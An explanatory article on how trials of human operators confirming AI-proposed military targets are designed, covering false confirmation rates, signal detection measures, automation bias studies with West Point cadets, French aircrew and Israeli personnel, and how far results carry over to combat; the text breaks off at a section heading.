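# Participant selection and task realism in human-in-the-loop targeting trials

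## What a targeting trial measures and what has to carry over

In a human-in-the-loop targeting trial, a person accepts or rejects each target that a machine proposes, and the organisers count the mistakes. Armed forces and researchers run these trials to find out how well human checking works as a safeguard. The question is now practical because US forces used the Maven Smart System, targeting software from the American company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said during that war that humans always make the final decision to engage.

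A trial can try to measure how much protection the human decision gives. But the participants are often students, cadets or rested analysts, and the scenarios often follow a script. Whether the results hold in combat depends on what the trial measured and which of its conditions combat shares.

### One confirmation decision

The chain starts with sensors. In Iran, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A program called a classifier then sorts what the sensors record into categories such as "truck" or "missile launcher" and gives each object a score. If the score passes a threshold someone chose beforehand, the object becomes a nomination, which is the machine's proposal that this object or person is a target. A lower threshold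 finds more real targets but also produces more false nominations, in which the object or person is not a lawful or intended target.

The nomination then reaches the confirming operator, the person who accepts or rejects it before anyone uses force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes an illustrative case in which analysts see a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the likely harm to civilians nearby. Real operators may have less information. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) retells the reporter Katrina Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little view of why the machine had flagged each object. This is one anecdote, and it does not establish whether any of those nominations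 was false.

The time available for each nomination depends on how many operators share the work. GZERO Media puts Maven's capacity at about 5,000 targets a day, up from about 1,000 before the military added large language models. If all 5,000 went to human reviewers, a single operator working around the clock would have 17 seconds for each. With fifty operators on duty at all times, each would have about 14 minutes per target. A 30-second limit in a trial therefore implies a staffing level, even if the designers didn't intend one.

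Further steps come between accepting a nomination and launching a weapon. Al-Monitor (2026) describes how the software then assesses the available forces and presents options to a commander. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, the authorising commander and a military lawyer weigh the risks before a strike. In the Israeli chain described in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, an analyst judged whether the object qualified as a target, and a more senior intelligence officer could then confirm the strike.

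Most simple trials put one person in front of one screen, so they measure only the operator's step. If a commander would stop half of the operator's wrong acceptances, the trial overstates wrong attacks by a factor of two. It would be unwise to assume the commander will catch that many, though. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that Maven also assists the chain of command in approving strikes, so the commander may be looking at the same software's output, with the same error in it.

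### Counting the errors

The false confirmation rate is the share of false nominations that operators accept. Suppose a trial presents 200 nominations, 20 of them false, and the operator accepts 2 of those 20. The false confirmation rate is 2/20, or 10%. The catch rate is the share the operator rejects, here 18/20 or 90%, and the two always sum to one. Say the same operator also turns down 9 of the 180 true nominations:

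| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True nominations | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| False nominations | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| All nominations | 173 | 27 | 200 |

Other percentages from the same table look much better. Wrong acceptances are 1% of all nominations (2 of 200) and 1.2% of the nominations the operator accepted (2 of 173). Both percentages depend on the quality of the classifier. If the classifier does worse in the field and 60 of 200 nominations are false, an operator who still accepts one false nomination in ten will accept 6 wrong targets instead of 2.

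Twenty false nominations is also a very small sample. With 2 errors in 20, the exact 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 1% to about 32%, and that range doesn't include any uncertainty about whether the participants resembled soldiers.

A false confirmation rate of 10% can come about in different ways, and signal detection theory separates them. Sensitivity is how well a person tells targets from non-targets. The criterion is how much evidence the person demands before saying "target". Both come from two numbers: the hit rate H, which here is the share of true nominations accepted, and the false alarm rate F, which here is the false confirmation rate. The usual formulas are

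d′ = z(H) − z(F) for sensitivity, and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] for the criterion,

where z turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. The operator in the table has H = 95% and F = 10%, which gives d′ of about 2.9 and c of about −0.2. The minus sign means a slight lean towards saying "target".

If d′ stays fixed and only the criterion moves, the false confirmation rate can still change about tenfold. An operator who is anxious not to miss a launcher, and so accepts 98% of true nominations, will accept about 19% of false ones. An operator who is equally good at reading images but dreads hitting a civilian car, and so accepts only 80% of true nominations, will accept about 2% of false ones. A trial with no real launchers and no real civilians can easily get the criterion wrong even if it gets sensitivity right.

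*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports a gain in sensitivity without a significant shift in criterion. Intelligence analysts sorted real images from AI-generated ones before and after a training session that contained 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones. Sensitivity rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while the criterion moved by 0.12 toward answering "AI-generated", which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Most of the gain therefore looks like skill rather than a greater readiness to answer "AI-generated", which the mix of training images could have taught. Targeting trials whose practice rounds consist mainly of true targets need to check for the same shift in criterion.

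Published figures on "rejecting wrong advice" are not always catch rates, either. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten civilian datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection. When the AI was wrong and the person had initially disagreed with it, the person kept the right answer 80% of the time. But those cases were 13% of the total, and the AI was wrong in 23%, so in nearly half of the AI's errors the person had already made the same mistake unprompted. If those people stuck to their answers, people caught about 45% of the AI's errors. A trial can't produce a figure comparable to the 80% if operators see the nomination first and never record a separate view.

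### Four things that can differ from combat

External validity is the degree to which a trial's result holds for other people, tasks, settings and outcome measures. It always depends on the case the result is applied to, because a result that holds for a rested air defence crew in peacetime can fail for an artillery headquarters in its third week of fighting.

Trial participants may differ from real operators in age, training, experience or motivation, but this matters only if the difference changes how people respond to nominations. The task may differ in its images, display, time limit or share of false nominations. The setting may differ in danger, lack of sleep, the presence of an active enemy and the orders in force. The trial may also measure a click or a questionnaire answer, when the outcome of interest is an attack on the wrong object.

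Reweighting can repair some of these gaps but not others. If a trial includes both novices and veterans but in the wrong proportions, an analyst can reweight the results to match a real unit. But if every participant was safe and well rested, the trial has no data on frightened or exhausted people to reweight. The analyst then has to make an assumption about how fear and exhaustion affect performance, and defend it with evidence from elsewhere.

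Knowing that one is in a study is another difference in setting. List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, treats it as one of three features that separate economists' experiments from ordinary life, alongside selection into the study and the created environment. People who know they are being watched give more weight to what the observer will think. Economists can avoid this with natural field experiments, whose subjects don't know they are in one. The equivalent for targeting would be to plant false nominations in a live queue, where accepting one might lead to a strike. Participants in targeting trials therefore generally know they are in a trial, and may well check more carefully because of it.

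An unrealistic task may be a bigger problem for these trials than unrepresentative participants, though critics tend to raise the participants first. List cites a decomposition by Holzmeister and colleagues (2024), covering 86 meta-scientific studies, in which differences in design and analysis accounted for more of the variation in results than differences in population did. None of this evidence comes from combat, and students may differ from soldiers under fire more than the populations in those studies differed from each other. Still, recruiting soldiers may improve a trial less than making its task realistic.

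### Level and effect

A level is an absolute figure, such as a false confirmation rate of 10%. An effect is a difference between two conditions of a trial. Suppose operators accept 6% of false nominations when the display hides the machine's confidence score and 10% when it shows the score. The effect of showing the score is 4 percentage points. If fatigue in combat adds 15 points to both conditions, the rates become 21% and 25%. The effect is still 4 points, because an equal shift in both conditions cancels out in the subtraction, but the level with the score shown is two and a half times what the trial found.

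A claim about a weapon's accuracy depends on the level of the false confirmation rate, which is the share of false nominations that operators accept. If 10% of nominations are false and operators accept 10% of those, one nomination in a hundred will end in a wrong acceptance. If they accept 25%, the figure is 2.5 in a hundred.

Most psychology experiments establish only an effect, and often only its direction. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, defend this as the proper aim of most laboratory work and use a framework from Falk and Heckman to set out what each kind of claim requires. An outcome Y depends on many causes, Y = f(X₁, X₂, … X_N), and the experiment varies X₁ while holding the others constant. The direction of the effect carries over if Y consistently rises or consistently falls as X₁ increases and the other causes do not reverse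 the relationship. The size of the effect carries over only if the influence of X₁ is linear and separable from that of the other causes, which is a much stronger requirement. Carrying over the level of Y requires still more, because the other causes must either take the same values in combat as in the trial or have measured influences.

Levitt and List (2006) are much more critical of laboratory experiments but reach a similar conclusion. They regard the laboratory as useful for qualitative insights but poorly suited to precise estimates of underlying quantities.

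The psychologist Douglas Mook went further in 1983 and defended deliberately artificial experiments. He argued that many of them test whether a theory's prediction holds in the laboratory, or show that something can happen at all, and were never meant to predict behaviour elsewhere. A trial in which alert cadets with plenty of time still accepted obviously false nominations would be valuable in this way, because it would show that automation bias (following a machine's advice when it is wrong, beyond what its accuracy warrants) can occur even in easy conditions. Mook's defence does not cover using the cadets' error rate in a weapon's safety case.

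Even the direction of an effect may not carry over from the laboratory to the field. Mitchell's *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (2012) compared laboratory and field results in 217 pairs from 82 meta-analyses. Large laboratory effects held up more reliably than small or medium ones, and effects from social psychology changed sign most often. Jarrett's *Do psychology findings replicate outside the lab?* (2012) reports a correlation between laboratory and field effects of 0.71 overall, 0.89 for industrial and organisational psychology (the study of people at work) and 0.53 for social psychology. The higher figure might be the better guide because checking nominations is a kind of work, but that is a guess. The correlation also doesn't show whether levels carry over, since it would be just as high if every effect in the field were half the size.

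### Kinds of trial

In rough order of realism, the main designs are these:

1. A survey experiment puts short cases to a large number of people, which makes it cheap to compare groups, as the West Point experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) did with aircraft silhouettes, but it gives up workload and consequences.
2. A desktop simulation adds a continuous stream of tasks and a clock, at the cost of training time for each participant and so of smaller samples.
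3. An immersive simulation adds realistic equipment, noise and teammates, and costs specialised facilities and staff.
4. A staff exercise adds the commander, the lawyer and the arguments between them, but it takes up whole teams of scarce people and yields few independent decisions.
5. A field test with live units adds real sensors, terrain, weather and tiredness, and is expensive, hard to repeat and dependent on an independent record of what every object really was.

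The trials are ordered by their surroundings, not by how well they measure error. In a desktop simulation, *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) had 18 participants sort tasks as hostile or nonhostile in 24 two-minute rounds, and measured true and false positive rates at four task loads. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) used a wargame with expert players, who are much closer to the people who would hold these jobs. The players were told that an AI system was 70–85% or 95–99% accurate and chose orders, including whether the AI or a human should decide on targets and on firing. Their choices show how far experts would delegate, but the study has no false confirmation rate because nobody in the game checked a series of nominations against known answers.

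Realism also reduces the number of errors a trial can observe. A survey with 1,000 respondents and two false nominations each gives 2,000 chances to make the mistake. A field test needs a physical decoy or a civilian vehicle for each false nomination and may include only 20, so the interval is again 1% to 32%.

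## Students, cadets and serving personnel compared

Most experiments on machine advice recruit people with no background in the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Twenty used novices, and two used people who knew the subject or already worked with AI. The most common settings were education and business, with seven experiments each, followed by leisure, sport and the arts with five.

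Experiments on human-AI teams are also hard to pool because the teams differ so much. Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 papers into five types of team in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* The same label covered both a person and an AI checking faces at the entrance to a restricted building and two people and an AI taking reconnaissance photographs from the air. A result from the first team might not hold for the second, even with the same participants.

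Few experiments give the same task to both military personnel and civilians or students. Those that do are small or use young participants, but they give some idea of which differences matter.

### The aircraft task

Of these comparisons, the one that most resembles confirming a nomination took place at the United States Military Academy at West Point, where cadets train to become army officers. Its task comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents look at an aircraft and decide whether it belongs to their own country's military or to an adversary's. The two kinds of aircraft differ in how the wing tapers, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail.

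Respondents first complete five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback. They then complete ten scored rounds, five easier and five harder, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some of the aircraft's features obscured. In the most difficult rounds, one of the three features is completely hidden. The respondent answers, receives a recommendation from a supposed team member, and then keeps or changes the answer. Because respondents answer before receiving the advice, the researchers can distinguish those who switched to a wrong answer afterward from those who had already made that mistake unprompted.

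The recommendation comes from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and it is either right or wrong. Respondents also read in the instructions that the analyst or algorithm either has "undergone extensive testing and training" or is still being tested and trained. These combinations make eight conditions. In a ninth, respondents learn that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stands.

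Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how background knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. The chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. Because people could switch to a right answer or a wrong one, these figures measure how much they relied on the AI but not how often it misled them.

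Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this particular task differently. The West Point experiment tested this assumption.

### What the cadets did

*What is Human in Judgment?* compares 236 cadets, who took the experiment in May 2025, with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, because in the harder rounds respondents could not always check the advice against the picture. In the table below, the first three rows come from the paper and the last two are estimates based on its design.

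| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All such rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong recommendation | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as algorithm aversion | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Rounds with wrong advice (about half) | 796 | 258 |
| Switches as a share of wrong-advice rounds | 18.0% | 7.8% |

Cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%, a statistically significant difference. Both percentages are low partly because the denominator seems to include rounds in which the AI was right. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 702 people playing five easier rounds each should produce about 1,560 rounds with AI advice, close to the paper's total of 1,592. The advice was wrong in about half of those rounds.

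The paper's statistical model uses only the rounds in which the AI gave wrong advice, so its rates are about twice as high. After adjustment for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitudes to it, the estimated rate was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). These rates are better for comparison with other trials because the 3.9% depends on how often the AI was wrong. If the AI had been wrong in one round out of ten instead of one in two, the same behaviour would have given the cadets a rate of about 0.8%.

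The figures for algorithm aversion (rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, beyond what its accuracy warrants) have a more serious problem. If the AI was right in about half of the rounds, the 229 cases of aversion among cadets mean that they supposedly rejected 89% of the correct advice, which is hard to believe. The researchers probably counted advice as followed only when the respondent switched answers. A cadet who said "enemy", heard "enemy" from the AI and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The paper acknowledges that its measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. But it concludes that aversion is much more common than automation bias in both groups, and that conclusion probably results from the coding. The similarity of the two groups' aversion rates doesn't show much either.

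These percentages leave out people who had already made the AI's mistake before seeing its advice, so they are not false confirmation rates. We can make a rough estimate of those rates by assuming that first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, where cadets got 77% right and the public 52%. About 59 of the cadets' 258 wrong-advice rounds would then have begun with a wrong answer that matched the advice. Adding the 20 switches gives 79 wrong final answers, or 31%. The same calculation for the public gives about 66%. The true figures could well be higher, because the scored rounds had time limits and hidden features and the practice rounds did not. "Wrong advice" also includes calling an enemy aircraft friendly, but only calling a friendly aircraft an enemy corresponds to a false nomination.

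The 3.9% figure could misstate the rate at which cadets approve bad targets by a factor of eight, before accounting for how cadets differ from soldiers in combat.

### Why the cadets did better

The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more resistant to wrong advice. That may be right, but the comparison does not rule out several other explanations.

One possible explanation for the difference is that the cadets could do the task and the public mostly couldn't. The task has two possible answers, so a person who guesses gets 50% right on average, and the public's practice score was 52%. The full nine-country sample scored about the same, at 53%. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to take advice from a source that might be more accurate, so it would be odd to call this automation bias.

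The gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds with two possible answers are a poor measure of skill. If everyone in the public sample had guessed at random, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.22, and the actual figure was 0.25. Most of the variation in the public's scores was therefore probably luck, and adjusting for a score this noisy removes only part of any real difference in skill. Low scores could also mean low effort, since the public were answering a polling company's questions and the cadets were responding to a request from the director of their own course.

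However, one bias works against the cadets, because wrong advice can only change a right answer and they started with more right answers. If practice scores are again a guide, cadets abandoned a right answer for a wrong recommendation about 10% of the time and the public about 35% of the time, a wider gap than the paper reports.

The survey dates also complicate the comparison. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become part of ordinary life. The researchers reply that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that most people still know little about AI. The first point applies to the pictures but not to how people respond to the words "AI algorithm". The cadets did know more about AI, scoring 0.53 on the knowledge index against the public's 0.27, and *What is Human in Judgment?* attributes some of the gap in AI background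 to the three years between the surveys.

However, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. Its coefficient in the statistical model was close to zero and not significant, and the same was true of attitudes to AI, age, sex and practice score. This makes the change in dates less worrying, but it also weakens the case that AI education protected the cadets. The only significant predictor was being at West Point, which could reflect training, selection, motivation or nationality. All the cadets attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Comparing the cadets only with young Americans would have removed the difference in nationality.

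The cadets in the sample were selected twice, first by West Point and then by their own decision to complete the survey. The invitation went to 529 cadets in a compulsory course, so it reached a cross-section of cadets, but only 236 completed the survey. Those who did received bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total.

The cadets were also students, with an average age of just under 23, and had not yet become officers. The experiment compares students at a military academy with other young people who have attended university, so it does not show how serving sergeants and captains would do. The researchers call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers. This group of cadets gave in to wrong AI advice less than half as often as the comparison group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

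### Experienced aircrew, soldiers and officers

*What is Human in Judgment?* describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. However, Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, had already looked for automation bias among French military aircrew. They defined it to include a preference for an automated aid over a human one, and they did not measure whether anyone accepted a recommendation known to be wrong. The American claim can stand if it is limited to whether people accept wrong advice.

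The French experiment had 37 student pilots aged 20 to 28 and 37 pilots and navigators from fighter squadrons aged 29 to 46. All were men, and everyone in the older group had real experience of close air support (attacking ground targets near friendly troops). In each of 64 trials, the participant read a description of a target and saw two satellite images of different places, one from a human controller on the ground and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. Each source had a stated reliability of 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and the participant had five seconds to click on the image that showed the target.

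The researchers had chosen the images so that both fitted the description and neither was more attractive than the other. The choice therefore shows which source a person preferred:

| Stated reliability | Student pilots choosing the human | Experienced aircrew choosing the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human more reliable | 76% | 89% |
| Both equal | 60% | 71% |
| AI more reliable | 37% | 28% |

Marchand and colleagues had predicted that older and more experienced aircrew would favour the AI over an equally reliable human. The experienced aircrew instead chose the human 71% of the time. Student pilots chose the human 60% of the time, which was not significantly different from an even split (p = 0.07). Marchand and colleagues conclude that experts prefer the human more strongly, but the direct comparison between the groups doesn't quite support this (p = 0.08).

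There is better evidence that experienced aircrew paid more attention to the reliability figures. They chose the more reliable source more often than the students did, whichever source that was (p = 0.026). The researchers suggest that squadron training and real missions may have made the experts' behaviour more uniform. Age could also explain the difference, because every expert was older than every student. The experts had also presumably learned to trust human controllers by working with them.

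Marchand and colleagues were responding partly to a conflict between two earlier American experiments. Lyons and Stokes (2012) tested 40 people from an air base, 40% of them military, with an average age of 36, and found that they turned to the automated aid more as risk increased. Pearson and colleagues (2016) tested 126 students with an average age of 19 and found no significant difference between their choices of the human aid and the automated aid. Marchand and colleagues think the participants' age and work experience might explain the conflict.

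*Leading the Convoy* compares military and civilian participants, using a procedure based on Lyons and Stokes's. The civilians were 126 undergraduates with an average age of 19, probably the same people as in the 2016 experiment. The military participants were 29 members of special operations forces, with an average age of 38, who were attending an education programme at a US Army base. Participants chose one of three routes for a convoy, after an automated tool recommended one route and a human adviser recommended another.

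A significantly higher proportion of the special operations personnel took the third route, relying on their own judgment (p = 0.011). Somewhat more of the undergraduates followed the automated tool, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.11). Rejecting both advisers is an improvement only if the participant's own route is better. In a targeting trial, the same habit would lead participants to catch more of the machine's errors but also to miss more true targets that it had correctly identified.

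The special operations personnel also rated their workload lower than the undergraduates did, at 32 against 46 on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, and they saw less risk in the situation. In a trial meant to overload its participants, a rate of nominations that overwhelms undergraduates might feel routine to an experienced team. The designers would then be testing the two groups under different conditions without meaning to.

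Willingness to use force may differ as well. In *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*, Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006) gave a counterterrorism problem to military officers and then to students at a public university. More than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, compared with fewer than 10% of the officers. The officers were also more inclined to accept an option that was good enough, while the students looked for the best one. The researchers conclude that students are poor substitutes for national security decision makers but may be suitable stand-ins for the public.

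Officers who favour action in a policy problem may not accept more target nominations at a screen. If they did, trials with students would overstate how often officers reject true targets and understate how often they accept false ones.

### When a student sample misleads

Druckman and Kam (2009), in *Students as Experimental Participants*, argue that critics overstate the best-known objections to student samples, which concern all of psychology and political science. Their central point is that a difference between students and other people distorts an estimated effect only if the trait that differs also changes the size of the effect. For example, students are younger than officers, but this does not distort the estimated effect of display colours if the colours affect young and old people equally.

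They set this out in an equation:

y = γ₀₀ + γ₀₁Z + γ₁₀T + γ₁₁ZT + ε

Here y is the outcome, T is 1 for people who receive the treatment and 0 for everyone else, Z is a personal trait, and ε is random variation. The effect of the treatment on someone with trait Z is γ₁₀ + γ₁₁Z. If γ₁₁ is zero, the effect is the same for everyone, so any sample will give an unbiased estimate of it.

Druckman and Kam then simulate a case in which γ₁₁ is not zero. The treatment is a persuasive message, Z is how settled a person's opinions already are, and the true effect is 5 − 5Z. The message therefore moves people with unsettled opinions by 5 points and people with fully settled opinions by nothing. They drew three samples of 200:

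- In a student sample with 90% of people at Z = 0 and 10% at Z = 1, the average estimated effect is 4.5.
- In a sample like the general population, with an average Z of 0.5, it is 2.5.
- In a sample of party convention delegates with 90% at Z = 1, it is 0.5.

An analyst who ignored Z would get a different answer from each of the three samples. Including Z in the model would recover the true values of 5 and −5 from any of them, because even the student sample contains some people with settled opinions. Druckman and Kam conclude that student samples cause problems less often than critics think, and that critics should have to show which trait is responsible.

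They make this complaint about Mintz and colleagues, who suggested that expertise, age, accountability and gender might explain the gap between officers and students but did not test these explanations. The complaint is fair if the aim is to estimate an effect.

The argument holds only if the relevant trait varies within the sample, and in targeting trials it often won't. If the trait is experience of real strikes, a sample of undergraduates will usually include nobody who has it, and neither a statistical model nor reweighting can make up for that. The analyst also has to know which trait to measure. Druckman and Kam compared students with other Americans on the main political traits in a 2006 survey and found them similar in party loyalty, ideology and social trust. This is reassuring for experiments on campaign messages but has little bearing on reading satellite images.

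There is some evidence that participants with more military training not only differ in their average responses but also respond more strongly to information about reliability. The West Point cadets switched their answers almost twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the young public. In the French experiment, making the human the more reliable source instead of the AI raised the proportion choosing the human by 61 percentage points among experienced aircrew and by 39 among student pilots. A trial with civilian students might therefore underestimate the benefit of showing operators how reliable a classifier is. The West Point evidence is weakened by its reliance on separate significance tests in each group rather than a test of the difference between them, but the French result is consistent with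 it.

Students also differ from each other. Lupton (2019), in *The External Validity of College Student Subject Pools in Experimental Research*, ran the same survey experiment on crisis bargaining between states at three universities. The three groups had substantially different demographics but responded similarly to most of the treatments. They differed in how they reacted to information about a country's type of government. There was little sign that demographic differences altered the effects. This supports Druckman and Kam on treatment effects, but it doesn't show that any of the groups resembles a military unit.

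Druckman and Kam's defence of student samples does not extend to estimating a population's average, for which they write that an unrepresentative sample would be the wrong tool. In their equation, a trait can have a large direct influence on the outcome (γ₀₁) even when it does not change the treatment's effect (γ₁₁ = 0). Students will then give the right effect but the wrong average level, and a weapon's safety case depends on the level.

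### What expertise changes

The most obvious advantage of experience is skill at the task, which raises sensitivity (d′) in signal detection terms. If the cadets were equally good at recognising friendly and enemy aircraft, their 77% accuracy in practice corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5. The public's 52% corresponds to 0.1, or almost no ability to tell the two apart. Cadets don't identify aircraft for a living, so this difference probably reflects attention and aptitude more than training. A trained imagery analyst could do better still on real images but no better than a cadet on simplified drawings, which leave out most of what the analyst has learned to look for.

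Experience also changes the criterion, which can cancel the gain in skill. A novice with a d′ of 1 and no bias would accept 31% of false nominations and 69% of true ones. An expert with a d′ of 1.5 but a strong bias towards action (a criterion of −0.5) would accept 40% of false nominations and 89% of true ones, and so might look better to a commander who was counting destroyed launchers. The direction of the bias is hard to predict. Mintz and colleagues' officers favoured action, while the West Point cadets were wary of machines. When asked whether AI is more accurate than humans, more cadets disagreed than agreed, by 7 percentage points, while more of the public agreed than disagreed, by 27 points.

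People who use a system for months learn things about it that a briefing leaves out, such as which vehicles it confuses and whether its confidence scores are reliable. None of these experiments gave participants a chance to learn this. The French participants only read reliability figures, because the study was about trust before any contact with the system. At West Point, recommendations were equally likely to be right whether or not the instructions described the adviser as fully tested. The cadets' greater trust in the adviser described as tested was reasonable given what they had read, but it is weak evidence that their trust would match a real system's performance. A short trial with experienced soldiers has the same weakness if the software is new to them.

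Working habits are the least predictable part of expertise, since a habit of checking a second source could catch false nominations that a student would miss, but a habit of leaving the system on its usual settings could let them through. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 involving the American Patriot air defence system, in which three people died. Errors in the automated identification systems and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings both contributed. Undergraduates at the same console would not have had that habit, so a trial with them could not have detected it.

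"Serving personnel" and "typical military users", the phrase in US law on operational testing, are both too broad to settle any of this. They cover people who differ in rank, specialty and combat experience, and these need not go together. A colonel from logistics may never have examined a drone image. A 22-year-old imagery analyst may have examined thousands without ever being under fire, and an infantry sergeant may have been under fire many times without ever using targeting software. Specialty probably matters most for an operator's own decision because it determines both skill and familiarity with the system. Rank should matter more for the commander who approves the strike. Combat experience may matter most for how someone copes with fear and responsibility, which none of these experiments created to any serious degree.

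The existing comparisons do not separate these characteristics. The French experts differed from the student pilots in both age and real missions flown, the special operations personnel differed from the undergraduates in almost everything, and Mintz and colleagues compared officers with civilians. A more informative trial would recruit imagery analysts and soldiers from other specialties, with and without combat deployments, and give all four groups the same nominations. The groups would have to be fairly large. The West Point cadets' rate is based on only 20 wrong switches, and several decisions by one person provide less information than the same number by different people. If deployment made little difference among analysts, planners could use analysts from home bases and reserve the scarce veterans for trials of stress and fatigue.

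## Scripts, screens and consequences in the trial task

A trial that recruits experienced imagery analysts can still get the false confirmation rate wrong if its task differs from their daily work. The software may have been made up for the trial, the images may be unusually clear, and nobody dies when a participant makes a mistake. Few experiments change one of these features and hold the rest fixed, so judging the effect of each one means combining results from different trials with reasoning about how people make decisions.

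### A replica of a targeting system

Researchers can invent a display or copy a real one. For *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a detailed replica of an AI system for military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

Participants received intelligence about a possible target, either from the AI system or from human analysts, and decided whether to approve a strike. They were less willing to approve when the intelligence came from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The second experiment added an explanation to the display. A reader's comment under *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, describes the explanation as three points of source data. The explanations reduced the aversion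 to the AI, and Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that more detailed information eliminated the gap.

University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey among military personnel. Neither that description nor the abstract distinguishes intelligence analysts from other soldiers or gives a time limit. The safest reading is that the experiments measured soldiers' willingness to approve strikes in a survey, which may differ from how trained analysts perform on the job.

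Approving a strike is also a different outcome from identifying a target correctly. A participant could accept that a building was a rocket store but refuse the strike because too many civilians lived next door. That refusal would be a judgment about proportionality (whether the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain) and wouldn't show whether the participant could spot a false nomination. By contrast, the cadets in *What is Human in Judgment?* had to identify aircraft, and each picture had a right answer.

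When a trial compares AI with human analysts, a preference for the analysts' intelligence doesn't rule out automation bias. If participants approved 60% of the analysts' false targets and 50% of the AI's, the experiment would record algorithm aversion, even though participants still approved half of the AI's false targets.

The explanations could have made false confirmations more or less common. Suppose an operator with a d′ of 2 is reluctant to trust the AI (a criterion of 0.5) and so accepts 69% of true nominations and 7% of false ones. If an explanation removes the reluctance but adds no skill, the operator will accept 84% of true nominations and 16% of false ones. For the operator to accept 84% of true nominations and still only 7% of false ones, the explanation would have to raise d′ to about 2.5. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* reports that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations,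 which might mean more skill, but approval rates alone can't show whether operators became more skilled or only more willing to accept nominations.

Copying the real interface is still worthwhile, because the experiments found that the information on the screen changed people's decisions. An invented display will probably lower false confirmations if it shows more of the evidence than the real software does. For example, a trial might show a clear picture with every nomination, while the real operator sees a score and a location. A display that leaves out something operators normally check would have the opposite effect. Showing too much seems the more likely mistake, since designers want participants to understand the task quickly, but this is a guess. Measuring the effect of an invented display would require giving operators the same false nominations on both that display and the real one.

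### Is automation bias an assumption?

Shereshevsky uses the experiments to argue that legal and ethical scholars often assume, usually without empirical evidence, that people will defer to AI targeting recommendations until human judgment becomes a rubber stamp. In his view, these scholars mostly overlook algorithm aversion, which often appears in high-risk decisions, and repeat their claim so often that it could become conventional wisdom before anyone knows whether it is true. He adds that his own work is a single study with clear limitations.

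An obvious objection is that a survey can't show what happens under pressure. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that time pressure, cognitive limits and opaque systems can together leave people with little influence over a decision they formally control. If participants in the Israeli experiments could take their time, as people usually can in a survey, at least the time pressure was missing. It would have been present in Gaza if checks took about 20 seconds, as one Israeli officer claimed according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026). The Israeli military, however, says analysts must investigate each suggestion independently.

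Shereshevsky is right that a 20-second approval doesn't show that the target was false, and that Amoroso and colleagues have presented an argument without measurements. But his experiments can't show that operators would reject false nominations when rushed, which a safety case would need to establish. The two sides could settle much of this with the existing replica by planting nominations known to be false and randomly giving each participant either 20 seconds or several minutes. With 2,000 participants and two false nominations each, they could detect a difference of three or four percentage points in the false confirmation rate.

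### Labels on a video feed

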